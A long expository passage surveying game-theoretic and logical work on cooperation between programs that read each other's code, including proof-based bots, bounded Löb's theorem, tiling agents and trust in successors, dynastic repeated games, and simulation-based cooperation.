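When FairBot plays DefectBot, the statement "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" is true by default at level 0, so FairBot cooperates. From level 1 on, the statement is false because DefectBot defects at level 0, so FairBot defects. The low levels represent cases in which PA, or PA with a few added consistency axioms, is inconsistent. If all these systems are consistent, a program's real move is the one it settles on as the level increases.

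The method also shows that two copies of PrudentBot would defect against each other if they used PA for both tests. The second test would then require the other copy to defect against DefectBot at every lower level. That copy cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so the test would fail from level 1 onwards. With PA+1, the test ignores level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent.

The outcome of every pairing of modal agents settles after finitely many levels. Two of the researchers wrote a program that calculates it, and Critch and colleagues report that the program can run tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

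### Searches of bounded length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs eventually. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considered a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to k symbols. Later work calls it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If k is very small, DupocBot finds no proof and defects, even against CooperateBot. Critch showed that two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough, though one might expect them to defect even then because an endless regress can't fit into any finite proof.

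The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Let S be the proof system, let □ₙφ mean that S has a proof of φ with at most n symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose S proves, for all k, that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) is a length limit that grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold beyond which S proves p(k) for every k. For DupocBot, f(k) is just k, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols.

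The argument follows the six steps above, but each step now has a cost:

1. The self-referential sentence becomes ψ(k), which is equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k) for a smaller limit g(k).
2. If a proof has n symbols, S may need more than n to prove that the proof exists. Call the number it needs E(n).
3. If ψ(k) has a proof of g(k) symbols, p(k) therefore has one of roughly g(k) + E(g(k)) symbols, plus some multiple of log k. This total must be less than f(k) for the assumption about p(k) to apply.
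4. S can then prove ψ(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes about log k binary digits. For a k of one trillion, that is 40 digits.
5. When k is large, this proof has fewer than g(k) symbols. So □_g(k) ψ(k) is true, and p(k) follows.

The regress does no harm because a short general proof covers every value of k. Critch extended the result to pairs of programs with different code and search limits, as long as each program's limit increases with the length of the other program. Critch and colleagues also cover programs that randomise. If each cooperates with probability q after proving that the other cooperates with probability at least q, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q = 0.9.

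### The gap in the bounded theorem

None of this determines how large k must be. Levine lists the threshold as an open problem and asks for an explicit value for two copies in a specific system. Levine also asks solvers to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem needs, and then to use a "repaired cooperation argument". Levine doesn't explain either phrase, but the first fits one step of Critch's proof. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than certain other quantities. The proof then uses the resulting inequalities inside S, which assumes that S can prove them, but S may be unable to prove a true inequality.

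A counterexample shows that the theorem needs the stronger condition. Let p(k) be "no number below k encodes an S-proof of a contradiction". Define f(k) to be k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. If S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so it grows fast enough. S can also prove the assumption that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). If p(k) is true, the implication holds. If p(k) is false, f(k) is 0, and the implication still holds because no proof has zero symbols. Under the weaker condition, the theorem would then imply that S proves that p(k) holds for all large k. S would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

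The remedy is to require that S can prove the inequalities. This makes the theorem less general, but DupocBots still cooperate with each other. Their f(k) is defined as k, not by a rule that mentions contradictions, and S can prove the inequalities as long as E is a reasonably simple function such as a polynomial.

Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this for a particular system. Critch had thought it reasonable to expect E(n) to be proportional to n in practical systems, and he later assumed this in a paper with Dennis and Russell. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough, and derived the bounded theorem and the cooperation of two DupocBots without further assumptions. They verified the results in Lean, a programming language whose core program checks every step of a proof. A separate Lean library by A. M. Berns covers the modal agents with unlimited searches.

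Their Lean development has about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 are for proving the bound on E. Language models wrote most of it, but this doesn't affect correctness because Lean checks the proofs. A sceptical reader still has to confirm that the definitions express what they should, but there are only ten.

They didn't calculate the threshold either. Their bound suggests that a direct calculation might give an impractically large value. Since g(k) has to exceed log k, the argument works only if k is greater than about (log k)¹⁶. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, this happens only when k is above 10³². The true threshold could be far lower, because the bound is an upper limit on the resources needed to check proofs.

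### DupocBot against its mirror image

CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the two moves swapped. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other program will defect against it, and cooperates otherwise. It never exploits anyone, because it defects only against programs that defect against it. Two CupodBots with a large k both defect, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. The bounded theorem applies to them in the same way, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

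Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two programs meet. They saw a flaw in what seemed the natural proof, an argument from symmetry. Swapping the moves in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, but it doesn't swap them inside the procedure that checks proofs, which might handle statements about cooperation and defection differently.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. It adds to PA two symbols for the moves and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore always gives another valid proof of the same length. They also had to name the programs so that the same swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

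The outcome then follows in a few steps:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. Swapping the moves turns one of these statements into the other. Either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
3. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have found a proof of something false, which is impossible in a sound system.
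4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This result holds for every k, unlike those from Löb's theorem. It settles the open problem for this particular system. In a system where "defect" took more symbols to write than "cooperate", the two searches might not succeed or fail together, so the proof wouldn't apply directly.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected one of the examples in the earlier paper. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Critch and colleagues said it cooperates with CooperateBot, since CooperateBot never defects. But a short proof that DIMCID defects could be extended slightly to prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", because the first half would be false. DIMCID would find this longer proof and defect. A short proof that it defects would therefore make it defect,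 so by the bounded theorem it does defect when k is large, whatever the other program is. DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, so the two defect against each other, which settles another of the open problems.

### The pairings that remain undecided

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which make 78 pairings, including each program against itself. They determined the outcomes of 69 pairings for large k. The other nine all involve DupocBot or CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates".

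| Other program | What it does | Undecided against |
|---|---|---|
| DBot | Runs its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise runs further tests | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
| CupodTrollBot | Cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is CupodBot | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
| DupocTrollBot | Cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is DupocBot | CIMCIC |
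| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects | CIMCIC |
| DIMDID | Defects if it proves "if I defect, my opponent defects" | DupocBot |

The difficulty is easiest to see with CupodTrollBot. Against DupocBot, it searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one showing that its opponent is CupodBot, finds none and cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, so it needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

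A true statement about what a program will do is not guaranteed to have a proof within a given length. For example, a program could search for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so in a sound system the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is then true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

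The outcome of the nine pairings depends on how long a proof S needs to show that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols. S can always prove this by checking every string of up to n symbols, but that proof is enormous. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of any such proof is at least n raised to some small positive power. Whether a proof of about n symbols exists is an open question. If DupocBot could prove within its limit that CupodTrollBot cooperates, S would have a proof of about n symbols. If no proof that short exists, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets 0. If DupocBot finds its proof, both cooperate and get 2.

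The same question arises for a bounded PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues had asked whether one could exist, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that searches for both of its proofs within k symbols. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it must prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, which the copy does because its proof search fails. It is therefore unknown whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate or defect. The outcome between a bounded PrudentBot and a DupocBot is also unknown. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem by using a stronger proof system for its second test. A designer could give the bounded version a much higher limit for that test, but a proof that checks every string of up to k symbols is exponentially longer than k.

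### Proof cost, trust and unreadable partners

The simplest way to search for proofs is to go through all strings in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues use an alphabet of 100 characters, so there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100 alone. They point out that the theorems don't depend on the order of the search. If each program tries the proof of the cooperation theorem first, both can stop almost immediately. This works well if the designers know roughly what program to expect. For an unfamiliar partner, the programs would need good methods for finding proofs, and Critch and colleagues leave open the problem of building two DupocBots that cooperate on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues didn't run the searches either, because that would have been impractical, so they proved what the programs would do.

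Each player also relies on a proof system, but she can cooperate without believing the other player's axioms. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These axioms contradict each other, yet the two programs cooperate because both systems prove everything PA proves, and PA proves that both searches will succeed.

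FairBot is guaranteed to protect a player from exploitation only if the proof system it uses is right about the other program. Suppose Row's FairBot uses the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and Column's program cooperates if PA proves that 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. Row's FairBot will prove in its own system that Column's program cooperates, and will therefore cooperate with it. If PA is consistent, Column's program defects and Row gets 0.

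The argument also assumes that the programs reason in a system where Löb's theorem holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) develops logics without the theorem, as a better model of an agent that trusts its own reasoning. The paper leaves for future research whether players who used these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The most serious limitation is that DupocBot defects when the proof that its partner cooperates is too long to find, even if the partner would have cooperated. If the partner cooperates with DupocBot anyway, as CupodBot does, DupocBot gains by defecting. But if the partner would cooperate only with programs that cooperate in return, each gets 1 instead of 2.

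Critch and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because it rewards players for submitting programs that others can easily analyse. But simple code doesn't always help. CupodTrollBot is only a few lines long, and the obstacle there is the amount of work needed to prove that a search fails. Unlimited searches don't entirely remove the problem either. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of cautious FairBots that rely on longer and longer chains of consistency assumptions. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot can reach mutual cooperation with only finitely many of them.

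## Whether an agent can trust its successor

FairBot needs a proof about a single move by another program, but an agent that builds a successor, or rewrites its own code, needs to know that the successor will choose well in situations the agent can't list in advance. If the agent could work out every choice beforehand, it would gain little by building a more capable successor.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. In the paper, an agent must rely on general facts about how its successor reasons, without predicting exactly what it will do. The most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem.

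### The obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the problem for an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component can suggest a different action, along with a proof in a formal system T that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof, takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and takes the default otherwise. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that the agent never does worse than its default.

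Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design, which also uses T and has an equally good default. To approve it, the agent would have to give the following argument inside T:

1. The successor will either take its default action or take some action a for which it has a proof in T that a is at least as good.
2. If it takes the default, there is nothing more to show.
3. If it has a proof about a, then a really is at least as good as the default.

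The third step needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "action a is at least as good as the default". By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. T would therefore have to prove that every available action, including the disastrous ones, is at least as good as the default. If T proved □φ → φ for every statement φ of any form, it would also prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.

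Because both use the same rules, the agent would accept any of the successor's proofs that it saw, but it can't accept all of them in advance. Its human designers didn't have this problem, since they relied on the third step when they decided that the design was safe.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. By default, the machine stays unchanged, which amounts to replacing itself with an identical agent. It can't prove that its own system is consistent, and an inconsistent system might happen to lead to the best possible action. So the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying unchanged.

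### Weaker systems and an unspecified level of trust

Löb's theorem allows an agent to trust a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, let T₁ add the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But each successor drops a level, so the seventh uses T₀ and can't justify another.

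Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a way to keep the same system throughout, which they called parametric polymorphism. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. The new axioms state that if κ is above 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. The agent's goal also has to mention κ, for example "the world stays safe for the next κ steps". The agent can then reason as follows:

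1. The successor will act only on a proof that the world stays safe for κ steps after it acts.
2. If κ is above 0, the world will therefore stay safe for at least κ − 1 steps after the successor acts. The agent checks the first step itself, which makes κ steps in all.
3. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the agent concludes only that a slightly weaker version of the successor's statement is true. The system can't prove that κ is above 0; if it could, it would prove its own consistency. The axioms are still true whichever number κ stands for. They hold trivially at 0, their truth at 1 depends only on what holds at 0, and so on upwards.

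However, this method restricts the agent's goals. According to *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the designer has to divide the goal into separate time steps. A stronger version replaces κ with infinite ordinal numbers and can express a goal such as doing something eventually but choosing the deadline later, though some goals are still difficult to express.

Fallenstein found another repair, an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements. An agent can move along this sequence forever. These are claims that something holds at every time, where a computer could check each time separately, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world" in a computable environment. Fallenstein and Soares show that the class also includes comparisons of total discounted reward, because rewards beyond a late enough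 date can change the total only slightly.

### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice in the next round with the same code. Fallenstein and Soares give its reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If I don't press now, then in the next round I will either press or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if I wait again.
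2. Whatever I prove in the next round will be true.
3. The button will therefore get pressed either way, so I can wait.

The agent waits, and since every later round is the same, it never presses the button. Its preferences stay the same in every round, unlike those of Strotz's consumer, who puts things off only because her preferences change as the day approaches.

Löb's theorem rules out the second step. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle to self-trust therefore prevents the paradox, and a good repair has to remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox.

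Parametric polymorphism succeeds here. The agent's goal becomes "the button gets pressed within κ rounds". If κ is 0, the agent must press the button now to meet this goal. It can't prove that κ is above 0, so it can't justify waiting. Fallenstein's sequence of systems also gives it no reason to wait, because "the button will be pressed at some time" isn't a claim that something holds at every time. But *Vingean Reflection* reports that with Marcello's Waterfall, another of the early repairs, the agent postpones pressing the button forever because it trusts its future self to meet the goal.

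*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs the paradox without formal proofs, using an oracle, an idealised device that gives agents consistent probabilities for their own future actions. Let bᵢ be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button, and suppose agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1. If b₅ were below 1, b₆ would be too, because b₆ can't be larger. Agent 5 would then have to press, which would make b₅ equal to 1. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every bᵢ must be 1. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent if nobody does, so the oracle can give probability 1 to a press that never happens.

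Commenters on that post questioned how much this matters. One blamed a missing base case, since the argument passes from each agent to the next without reaching one that presses. A fixed deadline, or a world that is certain to end, would supply the base case. Another doubted that agents could put off a task forever in real life. Discounting also removes the paradox, because with δ = 0.9 a press in the next round is worth 0.9 and a press now is worth 1. But discounting implies that a flourishing civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies is almost as good as one that never ends, and one commenter asked whether anyone would accept that.

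These objections make it unlikely that a real machine would wait forever to press a button, but the paradox is still a useful test. A repair that fails the test leads an agent to a false belief about its successors, and the agent demanded a proof to avoid such beliefs.

### Trust in one's later probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. That year Paul Christiano and others designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox arises in that system in almost the same form.

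*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced logical inductors, which have a more limited kind of self-trust. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Each probability can be read as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

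An inductor's probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 0.95, is at least 0.95, even if it now assigns φ a low probability. Roughly, this is because a trader could profit if the conditional probability were lower. If it were regularly 0.6, the trader could buy tickets on φ at 0.6 that count only if the later price is above 0.95, then sell them at the later price and gain at least 0.35 on each one that counts.

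Trusting one's future self requires more than the familiar rule that today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that an agent can obey the rule without trusting itself. For instance, an agent might think its future self will be completely certain about φ, equally likely to settle on true or false, and wrong either way. Its present probability for φ and its expected future probability are then both 0.5.

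Complete trust would be a mistake, however. Let φ be the sentence "my future probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the future probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so in that case the agent should give φ probability 0 and not defer to its future self. The theorem allows for this by giving the agent only slightly imprecise access to its later probabilities, with a gradual transition instead of an exact cutoff.

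These guarantees hold only in the long run. At any particular time, an inductor may not yet trust itself, and its early probabilities can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only beliefs, but an agent needs to know whether its successor will act well.

### Recent results on trust between decisions

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses actions directly. It defines trust this way: one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The paper applies this definition to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent responds to a situation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before it knew it would be there. This resembles McClennen's resolute choice.

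If an agent chooses its responses to all situations in one calculation, self-trust is easy to prove. If the agent's results depend only on how it behaves, and not on whether it rewrote its code to behave that way, it can include the behaviour it wants in the original plan. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation makes every decision, so there is no later reasoner to trust.

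The result is more informative for an agent that chooses each response separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose a green or a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice will be green with probability p, the expected value of green is $10p and that of red is $5(1 − p). It will choose red if p is below 1/3, and would then have a reason to rewrite itself.

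The theorem therefore assumes that no such problem arises. It also limits each modification to forcing one later choice. The proof compares a modification with leaving the code alone:

1. Forcing the later choice is worth the same as taking a similar action now, without the modification, and making that later choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action and a later choice.
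3. The agent expects to do at least this well if its later choice comes from calculating the best combination, even though it doesn't know which choice that will be.
4. It knows that it will make the later choice by its usual procedure, and the assumption about coordination implies that this procedure gives the same answer as the joint calculation.
5. It therefore gains nothing by forcing the choice.

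The argument depends most on the third step, as Demski and colleagues admit. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An undated research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the agent to be wrong about this by up to ε. The error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof, so no modification looks better by more than ε. For the agent to trust itself fully, ε would have to shrink to zero across all the relevant choices at once as the agent learned, which the note doesn't guarantee.

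Logical inductors could supply the self-knowledge that the proof requires, but Demski and colleagues see two difficulties. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary. The agent must also assign probabilities to complete descriptions of what it might later believe, and these descriptions are larger than any statement the inductor has yet assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second difficulty, but the claim that it leads to a theorem about trust is still a conjecture.

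Other recent work still relies on proofs. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor begins with a program that accepts successors it can prove safe but can't prove itself safe. He suggests that the program prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Anyone who trusts the proof system can then infer that the successors are safe, although the program can't draw this conclusion itself.

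Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes software that can change the rules it runs by if each change comes with a proof that an independent checker accepts. In her example, the system accepts a new rule that treats a number placed before other numbers as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because the rule leaves existing calculations unchanged. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result. The system doesn't have to trust everything a later version might prove, because the checker examines each change when it is proposed. But everyone has to trust the checker, and every later version still needs it.

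### Players who retire in turn

Economists have studied successors who inherit a place in a repeated game. They assume that the successors reason well, and ask whether these successors will have the incentives and information to continue a plan.

Suppose Row and Column each play for ten rounds and then retire, with their replacements arriving five rounds apart. Each player cares only about her own total payoff and doesn't discount later rounds. Both cooperate in every round, except that a player defects in her last round while her partner still cooperates. If anyone defects at any other time, all players, including later ones, defect from then on.

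A player who follows this plan gets 3 in her last round, 0 in the round when her partner retires and 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 19. She accepts the 0 because the next five rounds will bring her 11, whereas defecting would get her 1 immediately and 5 over those rounds. She is most tempted to defect in her ninth round, when defecting would get her 3 and then 1, while keeping to the plan gets her 2 and then 3.

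When both players had the same last round, backward induction left them with 10 each. Here the game continues after each player's last round, so there is always a player with future payoffs to protect. Jacques Crémer used this idea in 1986 to explain cooperation in organisations whose members retire at different times. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori proved a folk theorem for overlapping generations, which holds when players live and overlap for long enough.

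The punishment works only if newcomers know about it, because a replacement who hadn't heard about an earlier defection would start by cooperating. Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui showed in 2004 that a folk theorem can hold even when newcomers learn about the past only from their predecessors' messages. A retiring player has a reason to pass on helpful information only if she cares about her successor's payoff.

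### Dynasties that learn only from messages

In *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006), each member of a dynasty lives for one round and values her successors' payoffs as if they were her own later payoffs. The discount factor δ measures how much she cares about them. If everyone can see the past, the game is equivalent to an ordinary repeated game, because each member faces the same choice as a long-lived player would in that round.

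The difference arises when each player knows only what her predecessor privately told her. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the ordinary game survives if all players report truthfully and each newcomer believes that the others received the same report. Anderlini and colleagues justify this belief by treating false messages as much less likely than mistakes in play. A long series of past mistakes is then a more likely explanation than one false message, even for a very strange reported history.

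With other beliefs, a dynasty can end up below its minmax value. This can happen with three dynasties when each player makes a single move that counts in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other two players. Her payoff is the average from the two games.

| Moves | Row's payoff | Each other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| All defect | 1 | 1 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0 | 2 |

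Row's minmax value is still 1. The following plan, adapted from the proof by Anderlini and colleagues, holds her dynasty to an average of 0.5:

- A public random draw makes each round a shared round with probability 1/4 and a tribute round otherwise. All three players cooperate in shared rounds, and only Row cooperates in tribute rounds.
- If one player defects in a shared round, everyone defects in shared rounds until a second random draw ends the punishment, which has a 10% chance of happening at the end of each round.
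- After any other departure, such as Row defecting in a tribute round, all players send their successors an alarm. From then on everyone defects in shared rounds permanently and passes on the alarm. Row is still supposed to cooperate in tribute rounds.

Under the permanent punishment, Row's dynasty averages 0.25 if it keeps paying tribute. But a Row player who was certain that the punishment had begun would have no reason to pay, because no further defection could make things worse. If all her successors also knew it had begun, they would defect in every round and average 1, twice what they would have received under the original plan. The punishment deters Row only because she can't pass this knowledge on to her successors.

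When a Row player receives the alarm, either the punishment is real or her predecessor sent the alarm by mistake while everyone else received the all-clear. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, and δ is 0.9. In a tribute round, defecting gains her 1. If the alarm was a mistake, defecting also starts the permanent punishment, which lowers the value of her dynasty's future from 5 to 2.5, a discounted loss of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. Her expected loss is about 1.13, which is more than the gain of 1, so she pays the tribute.

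In a shared round she defects, which also gains her 1. If the alarm is a mistake, defecting brings only the temporary punishment, which lowers her payoff by about 1.07. The expected loss is about 0.53. She then sees the other two players defect and learns that the permanent punishment is real.

She would now like to tell her successor to stop paying tribute, and her successor would benefit from hearing it. But the successor will interpret any message according to the plan, and no message in the plan leads a Row player to defect in a tribute round. The best she can do is pass on the alarm, so that her successor at least defects in the next shared round. A larger vocabulary wouldn't help, because each extra message would mean the same as one the plan already allows.

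The proof needs at least three dynasties. With only two, a player who received the alarm could cooperate, send the all-clear and possibly bring both dynasties back to the original plan. If players care enough about their successors, a Prisoner's Dilemma with three or more players can produce any average payoffs strictly inside the range they could reach by mixing outcomes. With four or more dynasties, a similar result covers most games to which the ordinary folk theorem applies.

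This result depends on assumptions that many real dynasties wouldn't satisfy. Row's descendants can learn about the past only from messages, because they have no accounts or other records to consult. The result also needs the right balance between the two explanations of an alarm. In the example, Row's successor would stop paying tribute if she thought the probability of a mistaken alarm was below about 0.44. Sequential equilibrium lets the theorist set this balance as required by choosing how likely different mistakes are.

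Anderlini and colleagues also prove that any equilibrium with payoffs outside the ordinary range must violate what they call inter-generational agreement, meaning that after some histories, a player knows something relevant to future play that she can't get her successor to believe. Honest reporting and shared aims therefore can't protect a dynasty unless successors also believe what they are told.

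The proof-based agents could read a successor's code and give it their own goals, but they couldn't establish that its reasoning was sound. By contrast, Row's descendants all reason correctly from what they know and want the same thing. Yet a Row player who has discovered the punishment doesn't trust her successor by Demski and colleagues' definition, because she would rewrite the successor's strategy to "always defect" if she could.

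## Cooperation by simulation

DupocBot defects when it can't find a proof that its partner cooperates, and some partners, such as large neural networks, are very hard to prove anything about. Such programs may still be easy to run, so Row could submit a program that runs Column's program to find out how it acts towards Row's, then makes the same move.

This works if Column's program always cooperates or always defects. But if Column submits the same program as Row, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, which runs Column's again, and so on. Each run has to finish before the one that started it can choose a move, so no run ever finishes.

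Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the series at random. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two rules:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate without running the other program.
- Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each run has a 10% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the series. The probability that the series continues past n runs is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. The series lasts 1/ε, or 10, runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies that move, and so on back to the first. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each player gets 2.

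### What a defector can gain

If Column submits a program that always defects, Row's program still cooperates with probability ε. Column then gets 3ε + 1(1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε. This is no more than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2.

Column could also defect only some of the time. If her program cooperates with probability c, Row's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and Column's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c. When ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with c and reaches 2 at c = 1, so defecting some of the time doesn't benefit her either. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium for any positive ε up to 1/2.

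Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the program's outright cooperation corresponding to tit for tat's opening move. In a repeated game with δ = 1 − ε, a player who always defects against tit for tat averages 1 + 2ε per round, the same as the expected payoff from defecting against the program. When two people play the repeated game, a patient player would rather not carry out tit for tat's threat to punish defection, but a player who has submitted a program can't change it.

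Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.1, Row gets 0.9 against a constant defector, who gets 1.2. Reducing ε to 0.001 almost eliminates the loss but raises the average number of runs to 1,000. Oesterheld told Filan (2026) on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP that a compiler could avoid much of this work by recognising that the two programs will only keep calling each other until one cooperates, and skipping to the result.

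The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, where defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Oesterheld isn't sure this is a fault. Column might choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, and each later program cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with the one before it. When Row's program faces CooperateBot, it may be in a simulation run by the next program on the list. Defecting earns Row 1 more if CooperateBot is Column's real program, but 2 less if the next one is. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if each program on the list is at least half as likely as the one before.

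Filan replied that most objects in the world aren't testing anyone, and that people do enter naive programs in tournaments. Oesterheld agreed that a tournament program should try to exploit them. They are hard to recognise, because Row needs to know whether Column's program would still cooperate if Row's program defected, and running Column's program against DefectBot shows only how it treats DefectBot.

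### Three or more players

A program with two opponents would naturally simulate both. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so for ε below 1/2 the runs multiply faster than they end. A run halts if it cooperates at once, which has probability ε, or if both of the runs it starts halt. Its probability of halting, h, therefore satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, the solution that applies is h = ε/(1 − ε), so with ε = 0.1 a run halts only one time in nine.

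A single simulation is enough in the three-player dilemma where each player makes one move against both of the others and receives the average payoff. A program can simulate one opponent at random and copy her move. Cooper and colleagues calculate, for a game with the same incentives, that cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3. One simulation suffices because a program that defects in response punishes both opponents, so it doesn't need to identify who defected first.

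Cooper and colleagues also give a game in which a program does need to determine why another program defected. The first player can punish either of the other two players by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If her program simulates the third player's program and it defects, that one simulation doesn't show whether the third player defected unprovoked or to punish the second.

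The solution treats randomness as an input. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and can choose which list to give the programs it simulates. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04.

1. The program looks for the first number below ε, which is 0.04 in third place. It concludes that two rounds have already happened.
2. To find the first round, it runs every program, including itself, on the list without its first two numbers. Each one finds 0.04 immediately and moves without any history.
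3. To find the second round, it runs them all on the list without its first number. They find 0.04 in second place, so they simulate the first round and respond to it.
4. The program then has a record of two rounds and chooses its move as a strategy for a repeated game would.

Every simulation halts because all of them eventually reach the same 0.04. Many of the runs are duplicates, so the program should store their results. Without storage, the average running time is infinite when ε is small, but with it the time grows only as a power of 1/ε. The program can also use strategies that require a longer memory than tit for tat, such as grim trigger.

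### What shared randomness adds

If all the players' programs receive the same list of random numbers, they simulate the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove that the program game then corresponds to a repeated game with discount factor δ = 1 − ε. This gives a folk theorem for any number of players, covering all payoffs that the players could reach by randomising together and that give each player more than her minmax value. The programs also have to punish any player who uses private random numbers, because the others can't predict her real move from a simulation.

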